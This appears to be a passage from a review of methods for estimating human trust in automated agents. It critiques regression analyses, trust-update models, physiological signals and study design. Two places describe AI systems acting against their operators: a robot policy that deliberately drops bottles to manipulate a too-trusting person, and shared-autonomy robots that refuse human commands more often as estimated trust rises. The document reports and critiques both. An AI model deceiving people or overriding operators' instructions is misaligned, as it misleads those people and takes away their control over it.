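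predicted trust = intercept + b₁ × control time + b₂ × recall + …

The intercept is a constant that lets the model predict a trust rating above zero even when all the measures are zero. R² then compares the model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average rating every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared distances from the average).

Some of the published results can't come from such a regression. These are five of the twelve models in the paper:

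| Predictors | "Mean square error" | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Control time, precision, recall, F1, difficulty, workload, gender and age | 2,491.9 | 0.915 |
| Control time and the three performance scores | 4,717.9 | 0.867 |
| Recall | 17,253.2 | 0.793 |
| Age | 14,927.5 | 0.686 |
| Control time | 1,830.2 | 0.082 |

Age seems to explain 69 percent of the variance in trust, although its correlation with trust is only 0.08. With one predictor and an intercept, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, so age's R² should be close to 0.01. Control time has the strongest correlation with trust but the lowest R². The values in the "mean square error" column also can't be literal mean square errors, because on a scale from 1 to 11 even a guess at the wrong end is off by only 10 points, a squared error of 100.

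All of this makes sense if the regression had no intercept. Statistical software then usually calculates R² differently, by comparing the model with a prediction of zero for every trust rating. Since the lowest possible rating was 1 and the average was 5.8, almost any model does better than that. For example, a model based only on age can multiply each player's age by 0.21. For a player of the average age, 27, it predicts 5.7, which is close to the average rating. This works because the players' ages are all positive and roughly similar, and any other measure with those properties, such as shoe size, would work about as well.

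Control time predicts trust poorly for a related reason. Without an intercept, a model that uses only control time must predict zero trust when control time is zero. But players hardly ever corrected the perfect agent, which they trusted most.

The "mean square error" column makes it possible to test this explanation. Its values appear to be the sum of squares that each model explains, divided by the number of predictors. If so, multiplying by the number of predictors and dividing by R² should give the same total for every model:

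- full model: 2,491.9 × 8 / 0.915 = 21,787
- control time and performance: 4,717.9 × 4 / 0.867 = 21,767
- recall: 17,253.2 × 1 / 0.793 = 21,757
- age: 14,927.5 × 1 / 0.686 = 21,760.

The other models give similar totals. The model that uses control time alone gives 22,320, but only because the paper adjusts R² slightly for the number of predictors, which matters more when R² is small. Without the adjustment, every total is about 21,750.

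The size of this total shows that the regressions have no intercept. The paper reports an average trust rating and a margin for each agent. If the margins are standard errors over 90 ratings each, the squares of all 450 ratings add up to about 21,740, almost exactly the total from the regressions. An ordinary R² uses the squared distances of the ratings from their average, which add up to only about 6,570.

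It is easy to leave out the intercept by mistake. Daronnat names statsmodels among the software used for the analyses, and the basic regression function in statsmodels includes an intercept only if the analyst adds one. The thesis repeats the value of 0.915.

The published numbers are enough to recalculate R² in the usual way. None of the following figures appear in the paper:

1. The average of the five agents' trust ratings is 5.808. Predicting this value every time accounts for 450 × 5.808² = 15,180 of the total of 21,750. On the paper's scale, that prediction would already have an R² of 0.70.
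2. The remaining 21,750 − 15,180 = 6,570 is the variation around the average.
3. The full model's squared errors add up to (1 − 0.915) × 21,750 = 1,849.
4. Its ordinary R² is therefore 1 − 1,849 / 6,570 = 0.72.

For control time and the three performance scores, the squared errors add up to (1 − 0.867) × 21,750 = 2,893, and R² is 1 − 2,893 / 6,570 = 0.56. The same steps give these results for other models:

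| Predictors | Published R² | Recalculated R² |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.915 | 0.72 |
| All except age and gender | 0.894 | 0.65 |
| Control time, precision, recall and F1 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| Recall | 0.793 | 0.31 |
| Age | 0.686 | −0.04 |
| Control time | 0.082 | −2.0 |

A negative R² means that the model predicts worse than the average would. Daronnat and colleagues fitted these models without an intercept. With one, each model would fit the data at least as well, and the model using control time alone would fit much better. If control time's ordinary correlation with trust is close to its Spearman correlation of −0.80, that model's R² would be about 0.64, higher than the 0.56 for the model that combines control time with three performance scores but has no intercept.

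An R² of 0.72 would still be a strong result, but the individual predictions are rough. The full model's typical error is √(1,849 / 450), or about 2.0 points on the 11-point scale. This is larger than the 1.5-point difference between the average ratings for Alpha and Gamma. The model with only control time and performance has a typical error of 2.5 points.

The recalculation also casts doubt on the role of age and gender. Adding them raised the R² from 0.65 to 0.72, which Daronnat and colleagues take as evidence that people's general disposition to trust matters. But neither age nor gender correlated much with the ratings. They may have improved the predictions mostly because they partly made up for the missing intercept, as age did when it was the only predictor.

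### Did the model estimate trust or recognise the agent?

Predicting the average rating for whichever agent the player had just used, without using the logs, would have worked about as well as the full model. For example, the prediction would be 10.61 for Epsilon and 2.16 for Beta. Based on the published averages, the R² of these predictions is about 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the full model.

The regression may therefore have done little more than distinguish good agents from bad ones. A player who steers for one second and hits nearly every missile is almost certainly playing with Epsilon, which almost everyone trusted. Researchers rarely need a model for this, because they already know which agent a person is using. They would want a model to detect that one player trusts Gamma less than other players do, or that her trust has fallen since the last round.

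The paper also reports only how well the models fit the ratings used to fit them. A fairer test would fit the model to 29 players and predict the ratings of the thirtieth, then repeat this for each player. This test is especially important for a model that includes age and gender, which can partly identify individuals in a group of 30. A more demanding test would leave out all the rounds with one agent. If the model couldn't predict trust in Gamma after being fitted to data from the other four agents, it would be of little use with a new agent.

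### When the agents differ less

*Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, can't settle these questions because it describes the same experiment, with the same 30 people and the same averages. The published R² of its best model is 0.893 because the model leaves out age, gender and workload. One table also omits the minus signs from the correlations for control time and workload, so a reader who looked only at that table might think people steered more when they trusted the agent more.

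Three later experiments in the thesis are more informative. They used versions of the same game, but the agents differed much less from each other or didn't differ at all.

| People | What varied | Control time and trust | Recall and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Five agents, from very poor to perfect | −0.80 | 0.61 |
| 24 | Four agents with different kinds of error | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 96 | Which part of the screen was hidden, with one agent | −0.31 | −0.08 |
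| 180 | Visual aids, with one aiming agent | −0.16 | 0.26 |

Control time shared 64 percent of its variance with trust in the first experiment, but only about 3 to 9 percent in the later ones. One would expect this drop if most of the original correlation came from the large differences between agents. However, the later experiments also differed in other ways, including the rating scales and the difficulty of the rounds, and two of them took place online, so the size of the drop may not be due to the agents alone.

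In the experiment with 24 people, one agent made only small random errors. Each of the other three had a different fault for 30 seconds at a time: one stopped responding, one aimed very badly, and one moved back and forth between missiles without reaching them. These three had similar scores when they played alone. Players trusted the agent that stopped and the one that wavered almost equally, with average ratings of 44.2 and 44.7, apparently out of 100. But they steered for 13.2 seconds with the agent that stopped and 15.3 seconds with the one that wavered. An agent that keeps moving the crosshair to the wrong place may take more work to correct than one that does nothing.

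The experiment with 96 people shows that performance can be a misleading proxy for trust. Daronnat kept the agent the same but hid parts of the screen, in one condition darkening everything except a small area around the crosshair. Recall was lower in that condition than on a clear screen (0.72 against 0.77), but average trust was higher (4.11 out of 7 against 3.49).

Control time did better here, since people also steered slightly less in the dark (22.5 seconds against 24.0). They may have trusted the agent more because it could find missiles they couldn't see. But they might also have steered less because they didn't know where to aim. In the thesis's tests, trust differed clearly only between the dark screen and the one with its lower half hidden, where it averaged 3.64.

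Another possible cause of the weak correlation in the experiment with 180 people is that the trust question was ambiguous. In one session, every player had both a visual aid and an agent that aimed for them, and the question didn't say which of the two it was about. A player who disliked the visual aid could have given a low rating while leaving all the aiming to the agent.

### Checking a proxy against the rating it should replace

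Daronnat and colleagues want to infer trust from behaviour because questions during the task interrupt it and questionnaires afterwards come too late. Yet they judge their behavioural measures by how well these measures predict a rating participants give after each round. This is hard to avoid because nobody can observe trust directly, but it limits what the comparison can establish.

As in the slalom-robot experiment, a rating given at the end of a round can miss a loss of trust early in the round. The log may still contain a burst of steering that reflects this loss, but a regression fitted to final ratings will treat the burst as noise because it didn't lower the rating. Even a perfect fit would only reproduce the ratings, including their errors.

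When a player's trust rating doesn't match her control log, comparing the two can't show which is wrong. A player who steers for 20 seconds and rates her trust at 9 may be overstating her trust, or she may just enjoy aiming. When the two do match, the reason may be that players base their ratings on their own behaviour. Someone who has just spent a round correcting the agent may conclude that she can't trust it. Control time and ratings would then be strongly correlated even if trust during the round had little influence on how much players steered.

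The models don't yet save much time either. Control time, precision and recall are calculated over a whole round, so the estimate isn't available until the round ends, when the player could answer the trust question in a few seconds. The same measures might work over the last ten seconds of play, but so short a period would include few missiles, and the paper doesn't test this.

Jafari Meimandi, Bolton and Beling (2024) had a similar aim in a later study, *Action Over Words*. They used Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game, to study trust in AI partners of differing skill. They compared models based on questionnaires with models based on gameplay, and concluded that gameplay provides comparable insights without asking players any questions. This suggests that the approach can work for tasks other than aiming at missiles. But because these agents also differed in performance, a model could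 again do well by detecting which partners play well, so it would be important to know how well it works among people who play with the same partner.

An experiment could separate trust from the agent's quality by changing only what players believe about it. Before the first round, the researcher could tell half of the players that the agent had done well in earlier tests and the other half that it had done badly, then give everyone the same agent. If the second group steered more in the first few seconds, before the agent had made any errors, the extra steering couldn't be a response to them. The researcher could also offer a final round for money and let players choose whether to use the agent. This choice is also a form of reliance, so it isn't a pure measure of trust, but the researcher could test whether the rating or the log predicts it better, since neither had been fitted to it.

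## Estimating trust moment by moment

The regression models that Daronnat and colleagues fitted to their missile game give one estimate of trust per round and ignore earlier rounds. An agent that adjusts its share of control during a run needs a new estimate every few seconds, but a few seconds of steering provide little evidence about trust. Researchers therefore use models that start from the previous estimate and adjust it slightly after each event.

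### A hidden level and two rules

Most of these models combine an unobservable trust level with two rules. The first describes how the agent's successes and failures change that level, and the second describes how the level affects what the person does or how she rates the agent. To estimate trust from behaviour, software uses the second rule to work out which trust levels would make that behaviour likely.

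Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a model for a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the arm moves toward an object, the person can leave it alone or step in and move the object herself. From the ratings and choices of 222 people who did the task online, Chen and colleagues fitted this rule for how trust changes:

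new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation.

The values of α and β depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed the same or fell slightly when the person stepped in.

The rule for behaviour starts from b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with an object, which depends on her trust. Together with the points at stake, it gives the chance that she leaves the robot alone:

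value = b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure

chance of leaving the robot alone = 1 / (1 + e^(−value)).

Success with the glass earns 3 points and breaking it costs 9, while a bottle earns 1 point and costs nothing if the robot drops it. Suppose that b is 0.8 for a trusting person and 0.6 for a wary one, and that the robot initially considers both equally likely. If the person leaves it alone, the robot can update its estimate as follows:

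| Object | Trusting person leaves the robot alone | Wary person leaves the robot alone | Chance that this person is trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 65 percent | 14 percent | 82 percent |
| Bottle | 69 percent | 65 percent | 52 percent |

A person's decision not to intervene is good evidence of trust when the agent could break a glass, but almost worthless as evidence when it is only handling a bottle. Similarly, a driver who doesn't touch the wheel on a narrow bridge reveals more about her trust than one who doesn't touch it on an empty motorway.

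Chen and colleagues also fitted a version without trust, in which a person's belief about each object never changes. The version with trust fitted the choices only slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40 (values closer to zero are better). That version has at least three more coefficients, and the Akaike information criterion, a standard penalty for extra coefficients, would cancel its advantage. The data therefore only weakly support the idea that modeling changes in trust improves predictions of what people do.

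### One update by hand

A model by Guo and Yang, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, is simple enough to calculate on paper. It describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Good experiences with the agent add to the first number and bad ones to the second, and

estimated trust = first number / (first number + second number).

If both numbers start at 2, a success adds 1 to the first and a failure adds 2 to the second, then two successes and a failure have this effect:

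| Event | First number | Second number | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Success | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Success | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

One failure has undone two successes. The larger weight for failures reflects Guo and Yang's assumption that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones. In practice, researchers fit the starting numbers and the weights to ratings, so that each person can have her own. (The review misprints the rule for the second number, which should increase after a failure.)

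Each new success or failure changes the estimate less as experience accumulates. A failure at the start lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33. After 36 successes and 4 failures, the numbers are 38 and 10, and one more failure lowers the estimate only from 0.79 to 0.76. This is reasonable if the agent's ability never changes, as the model assumes. But if a lane-keeping system suddenly gets worse after a software update, an experienced driver's trust may fall much faster than the estimate.

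The order of events doesn't affect the final estimate. A failure followed by two successes would also end at 0.5, so the model can't capture a stronger effect of recent events on trust. Studying that effect requires a model that gradually reduces the weight of older events.

Between ratings, the Beta model uses only the agent's record, so two people with the same weights get the same estimate from the same record, even if one of them is resisting the agent's inputs. The model also needs to know immediately whether the agent succeeded. This is difficult in lane-keeping, because a system that could detect its own steering mistakes immediately could usually avoid them.

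### From plant operators to drivers

The oldest model of this kind comes from Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant experiment, where operators rated their trust after each of 60 trials. The model predicts each rating from the previous rating and from the plant's performance and any faults in the current and previous trials. Like the Beta model, it does not use the operator's control actions.

Xu and Dudek designed OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, for a person who supervises a robot and occasionally intervenes. It also takes the supervisor's behaviour into account. In the model, trust changes with the robot's current performance and with any improvement or decline since the last time window. The chance of an intervention then depends on trust, on how trust has just changed, and on whether the task has changed. The model includes task changes because a supervisor may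 take over simply to send the robot somewhere else.

OPTIMo can also use "up, down or unchanged" reports and full ratings whenever the person gives them, and it allows for some mistaken reports. If the person gives none for several minutes, the model still estimates trust from performance and interventions alone. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, Guo and Yang's model predicted trust better than both OPTIMo and Lee and Moray's model, on data in which each person had 100 interactions with the automation.

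A model by Gao and Lee represents the person's self-confidence as a hidden level separate from trust. Trust moves part of the way toward her belief about the automation's ability, and self-confidence moves part of the way toward her belief about her own. The difference between the two determines whether she prefers the automation or manual control. The model therefore includes self-confidence, an important cause of overrides that OPTIMo leaves out, but the estimator must then infer two hidden levels from the same behaviour.

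For drivers, engineers have used the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that changes while noisy readings come in. It weighs a prediction against a new reading according to how uncertain each is:

gain = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of reading)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction).

If the filter predicts a trust of 60 out of 100 with a variance of 100, and the driver's glances at the road suggest a trust of 40 with a variance of 300, the gain is 0.25 and the new estimate is 55. If the engineer had set the variance of the glances at 100, the estimate would have been 50. The result therefore depends on how well the engineer knows the errors in each signal.

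The basic filter also assumes that these errors are independent from one reading to the next. Heavy traffic can make a driver watch the road closely for five minutes however much she trusts the system. With a reading every second, the filter would count those five minutes as 300 separate pieces of evidence that she had lost trust.

### Different speeds for gaining and losing trust

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allowed trust to rise and fall at different speeds. Their switched linear model uses the equation

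next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G,

with one set of values for A, B and G when the agent performs below a benchmark and another when it performs at or above it. Near the ends of the scale, special versions of the equation keep the estimate between 0 and 100.

The 51 participants supervised a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors while also doing subtraction sums. They could spread the robots out, which made the search faster but detections less certain. Before each session they completed Schaefer's 14-item scale, which set the starting trust level. During the session they reported any rise or fall in trust, and each report moved the recorded level by 5 points. The simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. This method interrupts people less than asking questions on a fixed schedule, but the record has the usual weaknesses of a running total.

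Performance was the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate for the session so far. Williams and colleagues fitted a model to each person and sorted people into three groups by their two values of A, which determine how quickly trust settles at a new level when performance stays constant. The step counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published group values, which are rounded.

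| Pattern | Share of people | Steps to get halfway, poor performance | Steps to get halfway, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2 percent | 350 | 230 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6 percent | 57 | 230 |
| Optimistic | 8.2 percent | 170 | 24 |

Williams and colleagues describe the pessimistic pattern as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and the optimistic pattern as the reverse. Even the ambivalent group responded more strongly to poor performance, which had a weight of 24.2, than to good performance, which had a weight of 8.9.

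The label "pessimistic" may be too strong, however. That group's weight on performance is negative in both conditions, which, taken literally, means these people trusted the robots less when the robots performed better. The percentages also appear to correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which would mean that the optimistic group had only four people and that two participants are unaccounted for.

Williams and colleagues tested the models by predicting the same people's trust in a second session and comparing the largest error in each group. The group models had smaller maximum errors than a single model for everyone, and two of them also did better than the models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models were overfitted to the first session, which is plausible. But the largest error among four people is usually smaller than the largest among about 50,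 even if the model is no better, so average errors for the same people would have been a fairer comparison.

### Predicting overrides instead of trust

Some systems may only need to know whether the person is about to step in. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose a running estimate of override propensity, the chance that a person takes over from an agent that hasn't asked her to:

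new estimate = w × old estimate + (1 − w) × override.

"Override" is 1 if she overrides the agent at that step and 0 otherwise. With a weight w of 0.9 and a starting estimate of 0.20, one override raises the estimate to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 = 0.28, and a second raises it to 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 = 0.352. If she doesn't override the agent at the next step, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.352 ≈ 0.317.

Banik and Hovakimyan compare this estimate with a threshold, which in the simplest case is the cost of a human takeover divided by the combined switching costs of the human and the agent. With their example costs of 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and it would take seven overrides in a row to raise Emma's estimate from 0.20 to above that level. While her estimate is below the threshold, the system shouldn't count on her to intervene and might alert her.

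How long an override affects the estimate depends on the length of a step. At a weight of 0.9, an override loses half its influence after about seven steps. That is more than a minute if each step is a junction in Emma's hospital corridor, but about a third of a second if the software updates 20 times a second. The software should update the estimate only while the agent is steering. If Emma takes over and keeps control for ten steps, she can't override anything, so updating at each step would lower her estimate from 0.352 to 0.12 just when she is least willing to let the agent steer.

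Even a perfect forecast of overrides would not measure trust. Banik and Hovakimyan say that trust, mental workload and the importance of the task influence override propensity, but that the estimate doesn't model them directly. They describe an operator with a low propensity as "fatigued or trusting", but a fatigued operator and a trusting one need very different treatment. They also suggest that a consistently high propensity may call for building trust in the agent. But if Emma keeps overriding the agent because it turns the wrong way at every third junction, it would be better to fix the agent.

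In the published experiment, a simulated human and an automatic controller shared a simulated drone, so the estimator wasn't tested on people. The switching method was given the simulated human's propensity in advance. Its average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always had control and 45.6 when the automatic controller did. These are reductions of 6 and 11 percent, although the figures in the paper's conclusion are 35 and 47 percent.

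### Gaze, skin, heart and brain

Sensors can supply readings when the person is neither overriding the agent nor answering questions. Each signal also responds to things other than trust.

| Signal | Why it might follow trust | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | People may check an agent less when they trust it | Workload, traffic, and where the task requires them to look |
| Skin conductance | Unease makes people sweat | Other excitement, effort and heat |
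| Heart rate and its variability | Unease can speed up the heart | Stress, workload and physical effort |
| Brain responses to errors | An error by a trusted agent is more surprising | How rare and noticeable the error is, and attention |

Gaze has the most direct connection to supervision. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* and found that people with more trust in how well the automation works (performance-based trust) looked less often at the task it was handling. They found no such relationship for trust based on how the automation works or what it is for. Gaze may therefore reflect people's opinion of the agent's competence more than their trust as a whole.

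Shared control makes gaze harder to interpret. In a laboratory task where the automation has its own part of the screen, a glance there is probably a check on the automation. But a driver using lane-keeping assistance watches the road both to steer and to check the system. Workload can also reverse the expected pattern, as it did in Karpinsky and colleagues' experiment, so that people check the automation less when they trust it less.

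A small driving experiment shows that a gaze measure can be misleading. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 13 drivers monitored a simulated automated car that drove the same route in normal, aggressive and hesitant styles, and they filled in the Jian checklist after each drive.

| | Normal | Aggressive | Hesitant |
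|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trust from normal drive | | Significant fall | No significant change |
| Fixations longer than 0.4 seconds | 114.9 | 134.4 | 200.6 |
| Large eye movements | 9.68 percent | 7.19 percent | 9.21 percent |

Drivers made the most long fixations on the hesitant drive, where their trust had hardly changed, so counting long fixations would have been a misleading way to detect distrust. Li and colleagues suggest that these fixations may reflect doubts about the car's decisions. A simpler possibility is that a car that creeps and stops takes longer to finish the route, which gives drivers time for more fixations of every kind. Their average fixation was shorter than on the normal drive. The share of eye movements that were large is not inflated by a longer drive in this way, and it fell mainly on the aggressive drive, as trust did.

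Electrical activity over the front of the brain also decreased on both unusual drives, including the one that left trust ratings almost unchanged. Everyone did the normal drive first, so getting used to the simulator could have contributed to both the gaze and the brain results. Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't report how accurately the signals would predict a driver's trust. Future studies that report accuracy should also report the accuracy of always guessing the most common trust level. If drivers' trust is high 85 percent of the time, always guessing "high" would be 85 percent accurate.

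Brain responses to single events could in principle be more specific. Stites and colleagues recorded these responses in 24 people who watched a simulated AI system identify letters with 60 or 90 percent accuracy. A late response to the system's errors was larger when the system was more reliable, as expected if the errors were more surprising. In one of the conditions with 60 percent accuracy, people with smaller late responses reported more trust. In an earlier experiment, de Visser and colleagues found that higher trust went with a larger response to errors, but they measured a different response that occurs sooner after the error. Stites and colleagues note that no known brain response is specific to trust in automation.

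The method is also too slow for an agent that needs frequent estimates. Researchers average the signal over many errors to separate it from background activity, and a block of 160 trials at 90 percent accuracy contained only 16 errors. Researchers also need an exact starting time for each error, such as the moment a letter appears on a screen, but a slow drift toward a lane marking doesn't have one.

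Heart rate has a similar problem with timing. Stites and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving golf cart in which ratings, behaviour and heart measures agreed poorly, perhaps because they covered different lengths of time. The heart measures covered the 20 seconds after an incident, in which a driver may have braked, taken over and calmed down.

### When the agent acts on the estimate

When an agent adapts to its estimate of a person's trust, it changes the behaviour on which that estimate is based. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, built such a system for a simulated search and rescue game. A person and two robots looked for victims while a gas leak threatened to cause an explosion. The person could ask a robot what it was doing or send it to a building. A robot's level of autonomy was the probability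 that it would refuse an instruction that conflicted with its own plan.

The estimate of trust came only from the type and timing of the commands. The model gives each type of command a rate, which depends on recent messages and on trust:

rate = baseline × e^(sum of weighted influences).

The 16 students first played practice games with an obedient robot and an independent one, and rated their trust in each. Li and Zhang used these data to learn how each student's commands related to trust. During the main games, the software updated its estimate after each time window by finding the trust level that best explained the latest commands. The robots became more independent as estimated trust rose. When trust was low or had just been damaged, they explained their decisions or asked for confirmation.

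The adaptive robots had a higher success rate, almost 100 percent, and received significantly fewer commands than robots whose autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the practice ratings. All 16 students preferred the adaptive robots, though two still wanted to be able to override them manually. But only the adaptive robots gave explanations, so the explanations alone may have prevented some of the explosions. Li and Zhang didn't compare the estimates with trust ratings during the games.

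The number of commands was both evidence of trust and one measure of success, which could make the system look better than it is. For example, an operator might average six commands a minute during practice with a robot she distrusts and two with a robot she trusts. In the real task, the robot refuses several instructions in a row, so she gives up and sends only two in the next minute. If the software began with even odds and treats commands as random events at these average rates, it now calculates an 86 percent chance that she trusts the robot, rising to 97 percent after another such minute. The robot therefore becomes more independent and refuses more often, which gives her even less reason to send commands.

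The estimate can also be too low. If a low estimate makes the robot follow commands more readily, the operator may send more of them because they now work, and her estimated trust will fall further.

Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot not only adapted to people's trust but also chose its actions partly to change it. It moved the bottles first and the glass last. In an online test, 201 participants stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass than with a robot that started with the most valuable object. Yet average trust ratings over the course of the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this may be partly because early successes raise trust more than late ones. The intervention rate alone would have suggested a difference in trust that the ratings didn't show.

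Starting with the bottles also gives the robot little evidence of how much the person trusts it, because even wary people let it move bottles. When it reaches for the glass, its estimate depends mostly on the assumption that its successes have raised her trust as they did for the average participant.

Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it was likely to break the glass. For a person who seemed too trusting, the best policy had the robot drop bottles on purpose so that she would step in and move the glass herself. In the model, people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who discovered the trick might lose trust for a reason the model doesn't include. Warning her about the glass would be simpler, if the robot had a way to do so.

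Researchers can detect the loop more easily if they log every change in the agent's behaviour and include these changes in the model. They can also hold the agent's share of control fixed during short, randomly chosen periods and ask for a spoken trust rating in each. If estimated trust rises over the session but these ratings don't, the agent is probably responding to the effects of its own adaptation.

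### Testing an estimator

The first test of a model is whether it can predict the trust of people whose data were not used to build it. Pynadath, Wang and colleagues did this in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (2018), using data from 73 students at a US military college. In each mission, a robot declared 15 buildings safe or dangerous, and the student followed or ignored its advice. The researchers predicted each student's questionnaire answers from those of the students whose sequences of decisions were most similar. They compared this with a prediction based on all the other students' answers, regardless of behaviour.

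| Question about | Students for whom behaviour improved the prediction |
|---|---|
| Whether the robot is capable of its tasks | 84 percent |
| Trust in the robot's decisions | 82 percent |
| How rushed the task felt | 65 percent |
| Trust in one's own decisions without the robot | 65 percent |

These percentages are the share of students for whom the method gave the correct answer a higher probability than the comparison did. They don't measure accuracy, since even an improved prediction could be poor. The lower figures for workload and self-trust still suggest that an estimator should get information about these from another source.

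As in the missile game, the predictions may also work partly because a student's decisions help identify which version of the robot she had. Half of the versions stated how confident they were in their advice. For each version that didn't, about 40 students followed all or nearly all the recommendations, compared with no more than five for each version that did. A stricter comparison would use the average answer of other students who had the same version.

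Williams and colleagues' second-session test is less demanding because the models had already learned from the same people. They propose assigning a new user to one of the three patterns instead of fitting a new model. But they sorted their own participants using models fitted to a full session of each person's data, which a new user wouldn't have yet. A convincing test would assign a new user to a pattern after two or three minutes and then predict the rest of the session.

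Moving the estimator to a new task is even harder. In the search game, its main input is the rate of finding survivors, which has no counterpart in lane-keeping. Inputs that exist in both tasks can also change meaning. For example, a steering correction is harmless in a game but could cause a skid on a wet road. Researchers could start with a small change, such as fitting the model to one hospital corridor and testing it in another with more junctions and a different kind of error. If it fails there, they will have to collect new ratings for every new setting.

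The estimator should also do better than repeating the person's last rating. This rule is hard to beat because trust often stays the same for long periods. Suppose a driver gives 20 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and each is the same as the one before except for three that differ by 20 points. Repeating the last rating gives an average error of 3 points. An estimator that is always off by 5 points has a larger average error, but when trust changes, its error is 5 points instead of 20. Researchers should therefore report errors separately for ratings that changed and ratings that didn't.

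Williams and colleagues don't report this comparison, although their participants' reports would have allowed it. Since an estimator is meant to reduce how often people are questioned, the comparison should also cover different gaps since the last rating, such as one, five and ten minutes. If the estimator does better only after ten minutes, asking a spoken question every five minutes would be simpler and more accurate.

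## Planning a study that combines the measures

Suppose a laboratory wants to find out whether one visible failure by a robot arm lowers people's trust in it, and for how long. Participants move plastic cups from a shelf to a tray. An automated agent steers the arm except when the participant takes over by pushing a joystick. Each session lasts ten minutes, and the agent fails in the second minute. The researchers choose takeover rather than blending so that the log shows clearly who is steering.

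### How often to ask

Researchers who want to know how long a loss of trust lasts need to collect trust ratings often enough to detect it. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long search and rescue simulation in which people work with drones and ground robots. Participants rate their trust in each teammate every ten minutes, and one of the agents fails after about 10, 30 or 50 minutes. That schedule can track a loss of trust that lasts half an hour, but it could easily miss one that lasts two minutes.

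Trust in a robot arm may recover that quickly. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of an arm that was supposed to put a water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin flip, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The bet and the rating together gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). People who saw the gripper fail to pick up the bottle lowered their scores by an average of 3.40 points. But after everyone had seen two more videos, both successful, 95 percent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3.

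The score measures perceived reliability rather than trust, and participants only watched. Still, it is a reason to ask about trust after every cup. In the laboratory's plan, the participant and the agent have 20 seconds to deliver each cup, and the arm then takes 10 seconds to return to the shelf by itself. A loudspeaker plays the trust question during the return, so nobody has to answer while steering.

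### Recording each side alone

For a solo baseline, each participant delivers five cups without the agent before the main run and five more afterwards, which roughly cancels out the effect of practice.

The agent also needs a much longer test on its own, because the study depends on it failing only when planned. If it delivers 100 cups without an error, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent (the 95 percent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, each participant would see about 0.6 unplanned failures over the 19 cups the agent is supposed to get right. Delivering 300 cups without an error takes two and a half hours and lowers that upper limit to about 0.2 failures per participant.

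### Giving people something to lose

Trust requires risk, but some experiments include none. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found 12 studies in which participants had nothing at stake. Of 65 quantitative studies, only 20 had real consequences, such as a bonus or a tedious wait after a wrong decision. Most used virtual consequences, such as game points or a simulated crash. Virtual consequences may work if participants feel immersed, but those in one simulated evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

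The study can use real money. Each participant starts with $10 and loses 50 cents for every cup that isn't standing on the tray when its time runs out. Vereschak and colleagues warn that people may ignore small payments and feel too much pressure from large ones, so a pilot should include a question about how much the money mattered.

The stakes also have to give people a reason to use the agent. If steering alone were easy, a careful participant would do it from the start. The researchers can use the pilot to choose a time limit that people working alone meet for about 70 percent of cups. A participant who took over completely after the failure could then expect to lose $2.40 on the remaining 16 cups. Taking over would save her money only if she expected the agent to fail on more than 30 percent of them, so her trust could fall a lot without changing how much she steers.

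### Staging the failure

One failure by the agent should be enough to reduce trust. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) reports a significant loss of trust after a robot failed once in a navigation task.

However, the failure has to be obvious. Violette and colleagues also showed some people a video in which the arm threw away a reusable thermos instead of the plastic bottle. Forty-two percent of them thought the robot had succeeded, and the average score hardly changed. Failures to grasp the bottle seemed to lower scores the most, but the evidence for differences between failure types is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correcting for three tests).

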